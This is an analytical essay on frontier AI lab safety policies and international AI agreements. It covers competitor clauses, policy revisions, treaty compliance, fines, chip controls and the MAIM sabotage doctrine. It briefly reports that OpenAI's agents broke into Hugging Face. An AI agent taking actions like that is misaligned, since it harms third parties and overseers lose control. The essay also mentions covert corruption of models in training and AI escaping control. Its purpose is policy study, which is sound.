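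The public announcement is the most important of these restrictions because outsiders can check whether it happened. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the competitor's is weaker. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and the careless company scored 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still meet it. Other developers could then use OpenAI's lower score to justify their own cuts. Each could truthfully say that it had added little to an existing risk, but together the cuts would leave no well-protected developer.

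Google gives a similar reason. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) describes the social value of some protections as "significantly reduced if not broadly applied" across the industry. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if equally capable models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this passage doesn't require Google to announce that a rival's conduct affected its decision.

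Anthropic's commitments depend even more directly on competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

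Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The temptation to cut corners is greatest in that situation, which is probably also the most likely one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time.

Arms treaties also let members leave. Finke surveyed eight international agreements, most of them on weapons, and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, though they do cover withdrawal by a single state. A member leaving the NPT must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events forced its decision. The intermediate-range missile treaty required six months' notice. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to publishing a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so there may be no advance notice. Finke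 recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. A company could adopt a notice period on its own, which would give regulators and customers time to object.

### How the policies changed

Companies have revised these policies often, and not always downwards.

| Date | Company | Main change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
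| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added the clause about competitors; moved political persuasion out of the policy | Persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed wider solutions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its "ASL-3" security must withstand | Theft by the few capable employees added little to the risks at that level |
| September 2025 | Google | Sharpened the definitions of its thresholds and explained its risk assessments in more detail | Precautions should match the severity of the risk |
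| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
| April 2026 | Google | Added earlier warning levels and stronger security against misuse | Some risks become significant before they become severe |
| From August 2026 | OpenAI | Began rewriting the whole policy | Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023 |

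Anthropic made its May 2025 change eight days before it first applied that security standard to a model. Its argument was reasonable, since a criminal who wants help with a biological weapon is more likely to get around a public model's safeguards than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. But a company that narrows a requirement just before it has to meet it can't expect outsiders to accept its argument without evidence.

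The February 2026 change went much further. Anthropic's first policy, quoted by PC Gamer, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for dropping this commitment. First, tests had left Anthropic unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide some of the protections that the old policy implied for future models. In remarks to *TIME* that Semafor repeated, an Anthropic executive also questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

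thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every company's safety commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when others did not follow similar rules. It also made the change openly and before any model had forced the question, which makes it more like a state leaving a treaty than like Biopreparat. But some employees had reportedly assured outsiders that the policy would tie the company's hands. A commitment that its author can rewrite when it becomes expensive provides little of the reassurance that those outsiders thought they were getting.

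Anthropic also argues that the old policy achieved a good deal. It pushed the company to build better filters against requests about biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic's retreat could influence other companies too. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

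Anthropic removed the most sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers. Google moved in the other direction a year later. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of Google's April update, explains that the company's new security standard covers insider threats and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company called its new safety measures part of a wider tightening, not just a response to the Hugging Face break-in. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI was still working on a framework to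 make this a rule. Until the proposal becomes a rule, the stricter practice has less standing than the older policy it is meant to replace.

### What separates the promises that held

Inspection alone does not explain which promises held. North Korea broke its promise while under inspection, and the inspectors caught it. Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention seem to have complied without inspections, and Russia appears to have stayed close to New START's warhead limit after inspections ended.

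Whether a party keeps its promise depends more on what it would lose by doing so. States that didn't want nuclear weapons, or wanted good relations with the United States more, have kept to the NPT. Iraq and North Korea, which broke it, thought a bomb might save their governments. Companies have followed the same pattern so far. Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard, which it says it could do alone and at reasonable cost, but withdrew the promise that could have made it lose its place among the leading AI companies.

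There is some evidence that companies will voluntarily accept a moderate setback. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, and its *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI adds that it can't tell whether its rivals keep comparable standards. Google gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon and held back general release until testers had commented, according to El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?*. But the companies chose these delays and could end them at any time, and no frontier developer has yet kept a promise that required it to fall behind for a year.

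The consequences of detection also matter. The Soviet Union suffered little for 17 years of forbidden work, and Russia kept its missile. Iraq lost its programme, but only because it had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. In the five cases, other governments never detected a breach and then reversed it with a penalty they had agreed in advance.

Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. When Russia tested its cruise missile, inspections had ended, relations with the United States were getting worse and China was building similar weapons, so any of the three could have been decisive. The cases are also famous because the agreements failed, and the table can't include breaches that nobody has discovered. The evidence from companies is even more limited, because it covers about three years and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic watch one another so closely that their revisions are not independent.

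A few cases can disprove a general rule. North Korea shows that early detection isn't enough to stop a determined state, and New START shows that a limit can roughly hold for a time after inspectors leave. Neither case is enough to estimate how likely a given AI company or government is to keep its next promise.

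## Penalties and incentives that standards need

People who design AI agreements try to settle the consequences of cheating in advance. The responses they propose differ in who has to be convinced and how soon they affect the cheater.

| Response to a breach | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and sales bans | Regulators and courts | Documents that would persuade a judge | Months or years | The gain exceeds the fine, or the government itself wants the breach |
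| Cutting off chips and trade | Supplier countries | Enough to persuade allies | Days to begin, a year or more to hurt | The cheat has stockpiles or another supplier |
| Resuming development | The rival country or company | Enough to convince its own leaders | As fast as it can restart | Both sides end up in a dangerous race |
| Sabotage | Intelligence agencies or armed forces | Secret intelligence | Hours or weeks, if they have prepared | They hit a harmless project, or the victim strikes back |

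### Fines and lost markets

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can impose much larger fines on the maker of a general-purpose model, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the company to withdraw the model from the European market.

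Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and would gain $5 billion by skipping a required delay, unless somebody catches it in time. California's maximum fine equals about ten minutes of the company's revenue, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 99.9% to deter it. With the European maximum of $1.5 billion, the required chance falls to 77%. If the company also lost $10 billion in European sales, a chance of about 30% would be enough. Exclusion from a market is therefore a much stronger penalty than a fine, but it also hurts the hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, so officials will hesitate to use it.

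Regulators also have to learn of the breach. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that neither the Californian nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. It favours the reporting rules in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026 that would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. It also warns that enforcement in the United States alone could disadvantage American companies against Chinese ones.

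### Withholding chips

A state that breaks an agreement has no regulator above it, but it may depend on foreign chips. Suppliers can stop deliveries within days, but the chips already in the country keep working, so the effect grows slowly as other countries install newer ones.

A sanction influences a government only if the government can avoid it by behaving differently. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, whatever China does about AI safety. The Institute for Progress estimates that this gives the United States about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the ratio to well over 100. It argues that a longer lead would give American officials more time to manage risks and more leverage in talks. But controls that stay in place regardless give China no reason to keep a promise. American negotiators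 gain leverage from them only if they are willing to relax some controls in return for compliance and restore them after a breach.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but they would return 30 days after a member of the deal complained of a serious breach unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore couldn't use a veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. By then Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, close to bomb grade, for more than four years. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. An automatic procedure helps, but someone still has to start it and others have to cooperate.

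Some proposals would build the penalty into the chips. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. If several governments had to approve each licence, any of them could halt another's AI within days. A government could also use this power to shut down a rival's hospitals during a trade dispute, so few countries would accept it without strong protection against misuse.

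### Going back to the race

The victim of a breach can also resume its own development without a court, an ally or proof that would satisfy an outsider. Resuming development is the only punishment in Gan's model.

To restart quickly, a country has to keep its chips running and its best researchers together. Its rival may take these preparations as a sign that it intends to cheat. The threat to restart is also useless against small breaches. No government would abandon a whole agreement over a late incident report, because leaving would harm it far more than the breach did.

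### Threatening sabotage

A government that expects a rival to win the AI race outright may not wait for sanctions to work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected major powers to threaten to sabotage any foreign project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

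Intelligence agencies could begin with covert interference, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, they could attack the computers openly and, as a last resort, destroy the data centre. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research without people. Hendrycks and his co-authors are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

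Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but it is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas the nuclear doctrine threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and answer its main critics.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined country, because giving up a project would leave it about as badly off as having the project sabotaged. In the earlier formula, C is then close to zero, so inspectors would have to catch nearly every breach. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that pressed on would have to spend heavily on defences, and that the threat could steer it towards less risky research. Sabotage can also stop a project that the threat failed to deter, though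 perhaps not for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed an estimated 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them.

Jason Ross Arnold is more worried about mistakes. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage the project, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. Spies could also miss a real breakthrough, since they can learn little about better algorithms from watching chips and buildings. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. If each side fears that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to strike first.

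Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections and agreed escalation steps to reduce them. This is partly fair, but agencies that have spent years preparing an attack can act on a false alarm much faster than agencies that haven't.

The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how a race would unfold. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart, as does his colleague Oscar Delaney. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, warns that this could happen within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks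 and Khoja reply that it would take months or years in most projections. They add that red lines needn't be exact, since American generals have deterred attacks on the power grid without specifying how much damage would bring a nuclear response.

A vague line is harder to use for research automation than for a blackout, which is a visible event. Companies are handing research over to AI gradually, so a foreign government would have to decide how much automation justified an attack.

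MAIM also conflicts with the security standards for model weights. Barnett and Scher conclude in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly want countries to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would find threatening. But a company that reached SL5 would shut out foreign saboteurs as well as thieves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable. Countries could reduce this conflict by protecting the weights while leaving data centres above ground and open to inspection, but the isolated network that protects the weights would still block most malware.

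### Making compliance worth more

An agreement can also give its members benefits, and losing them when caught cheating works like a penalty of the same size. In the earlier example, a party would gain 90 from an undetected breach and lose 10 from a detected one, so inspectors needed a 90% chance of catching it. If membership also brings benefits worth 40, the party would lose 50 from a detected breach, and the required chance falls to 90 ÷ 140, or 64%. If those benefits also provide 40 of the 90 that the party hoped to gain by cheating, an undetected breach gains it only 50, and the required chance falls to 50 ÷ 100, or 50%.

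Access to AI is the most obvious incentive. A country that can use the best medical and scientific models has less reason to build its own in secret. This incentive fails if the country mainly wants military superiority, which nobody will share with it.

Help with security makes theft less likely, so a country that honours a limit has less reason to fear being overtaken by someone using its own stolen model. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to build a small data centre at SL4 or SL5 that companies could learn from, and cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a first version. Giving China the same help would be harder, because better security would make Chinese projects harder to monitor.

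Joint safety research could reduce how long limits are needed, and in Gan's model it also makes an agreement last longer. But many safety methods also make AI models more capable.

Researchers also need alternative work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to work on safety would cost $5 billion a year, far less than the companies spend on chips.

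### Chips for Peace

The closest AI parallel to the nuclear bargain is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and using measures such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the rules.

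The commitments in *Chips for Peace* depend on one another. A country that regulates its developers slows them somewhat, so it needs assurance that outsiders can't use the same chips to overtake it. Outsiders would resent chip controls, so they need something in return for joining. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a similar exchange, but it permanently divides nuclear powers from other members. Under *Chips for Peace*, any member that regulated frontier AI could still develop it.

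The benefits are harder to design than the controls. A member that receives chips for medical research could use them to train a forbidden model, and one that receives only online access depends on the supplier's goodwill. A coalition of American allies also has little to offer China, which already has strong models. The exchange therefore seems better suited to bringing in countries without a frontier developer than to restraining China.

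### Two designs compared

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, is the most detailed attempt to combine limits with enforcement. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. The institute's 23 recommendations respond to a July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research.

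| | MIRI's draft agreement | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely, perhaps for decades | Be able to slow the riskiest automated research if necessary |
| Limits | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² | None yet; officials would draft thresholds with companies |
| Research | Ban work that makes general AI more capable or cheating easier to hide | Past a threshold, encourage companies to move staff and chips to safety or useful products |
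| Verification | Put every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored site | Develop and test the tools |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort | Mainly reporting laws and a longer American lead |
| With China | Joint leadership of the agreement | Shared guidelines and talks on verification |

MIRI's limits are very strict. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the agreement would cover the equipment of many universities and small firms.

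The research ban exists because a fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to develop would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The Institute for Progress thinks the improvement may be at least tenfold a year, which would shorten this to two years. The ban would slow algorithmic progress, but a few people with ordinary computers could break it, and inspectors would struggle to find them.

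A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The agreement's executive council, led by the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. It could also order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but only by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The AI agreement should adopt the same rule.

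MIRI's agreement would need verification tools from its first day, but few are ready. The Institute for Progress concentrates on this problem. By its optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the tools. It proposes a contest in which teams run small data centres, sign mock agreements such as "no training, only use of existing models", and win prizes for cheating without detection or for proving that another team cheated. This is a good idea because it would reveal weaknesses in the tools before a real agreement depended on them. The think tank also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models.

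The early steps in the two designs overlap. MIRI also sketches a gradual path that starts with a joint declaration, a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and research on verification. Confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs would follow, and binding limits would come only after those. The designs differ most over the American lead in AI. The Institute for Progress hopes to extend it from about eight months to more than two years, while MIRI accepts that a halt would mean giving it up. China has little reason to help the United States build inspection tools if it expects American officials to use the extra time to pull further ahead.

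### Concentrated power and the risk of war

Strong enforcement gives somebody dangerous powers. Under MIRI's agreement, governments would monitor large computers, interview researchers and punish people for forbidden work. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse this, but they reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who doesn't would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative concentration of power. One of the Institute for Progress's five tests for any policy is whether it avoids a regulatory apparatus that is open to misuse.

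The military clause is riskier still. It lets a member use force when "credible evidence" shows that anyone, including a country outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker must explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat is gone. Other members promise not to retaliate, but a country that never joined has made no such promise. The attacker also judges the evidence first, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

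Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes did not settle the dispute, and American forces were bombing Iran again in 2026. Unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a data centre in either country could start the kind of war that an AI agreement is supposed to prevent. Force is therefore a more believable threat against small countries than against the two that lead in AI, and relying on it would make the agreement look like a tool for keeping others down.

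### Ending an agreement without a race to leave

Members behave differently if they know when the limits will end. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted battleships until at least the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934, when it was already designing the largest battleships ever built, and began building the first in 1937. A member that cheats also has less to lose as the end approaches, because it would forfeit only the last few months of cooperation if caught.

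Finke would avoid a sudden end by raising the compute limit in steps. Each increase would apply to every member at once, so nobody would get a head start. Choosing the conditions for an increase is difficult. Officials can easily check whether a year has passed without a serious AI incident, but a year without incidents among weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but experts may never agree that there has been enough.

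Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that imposes limits immediately and creates an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This lets an impatient government reject every proposed condition and wait. Keeping the old limit until members agree on a new one would remove that option. But Finke expects governments to be less willing to join an agreement they can't leave, and more tempted to break it.

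MIRI's agreement has no end date. A member leaving it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips. After leaving, it could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make an open departure fairly safe for everyone else, but the departing country would lose so much that it might prefer to cheat in secret.

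Finke's four-month notice period is easier to accept. It would prevent a race to leave only if the other members could restart their programmes within four months and the departing country stayed under the limit until the period ended. Inspectors would have to stay until the last day, because a country that expelled them before giving notice, as North Korea did, could spend the whole period training above the limit.
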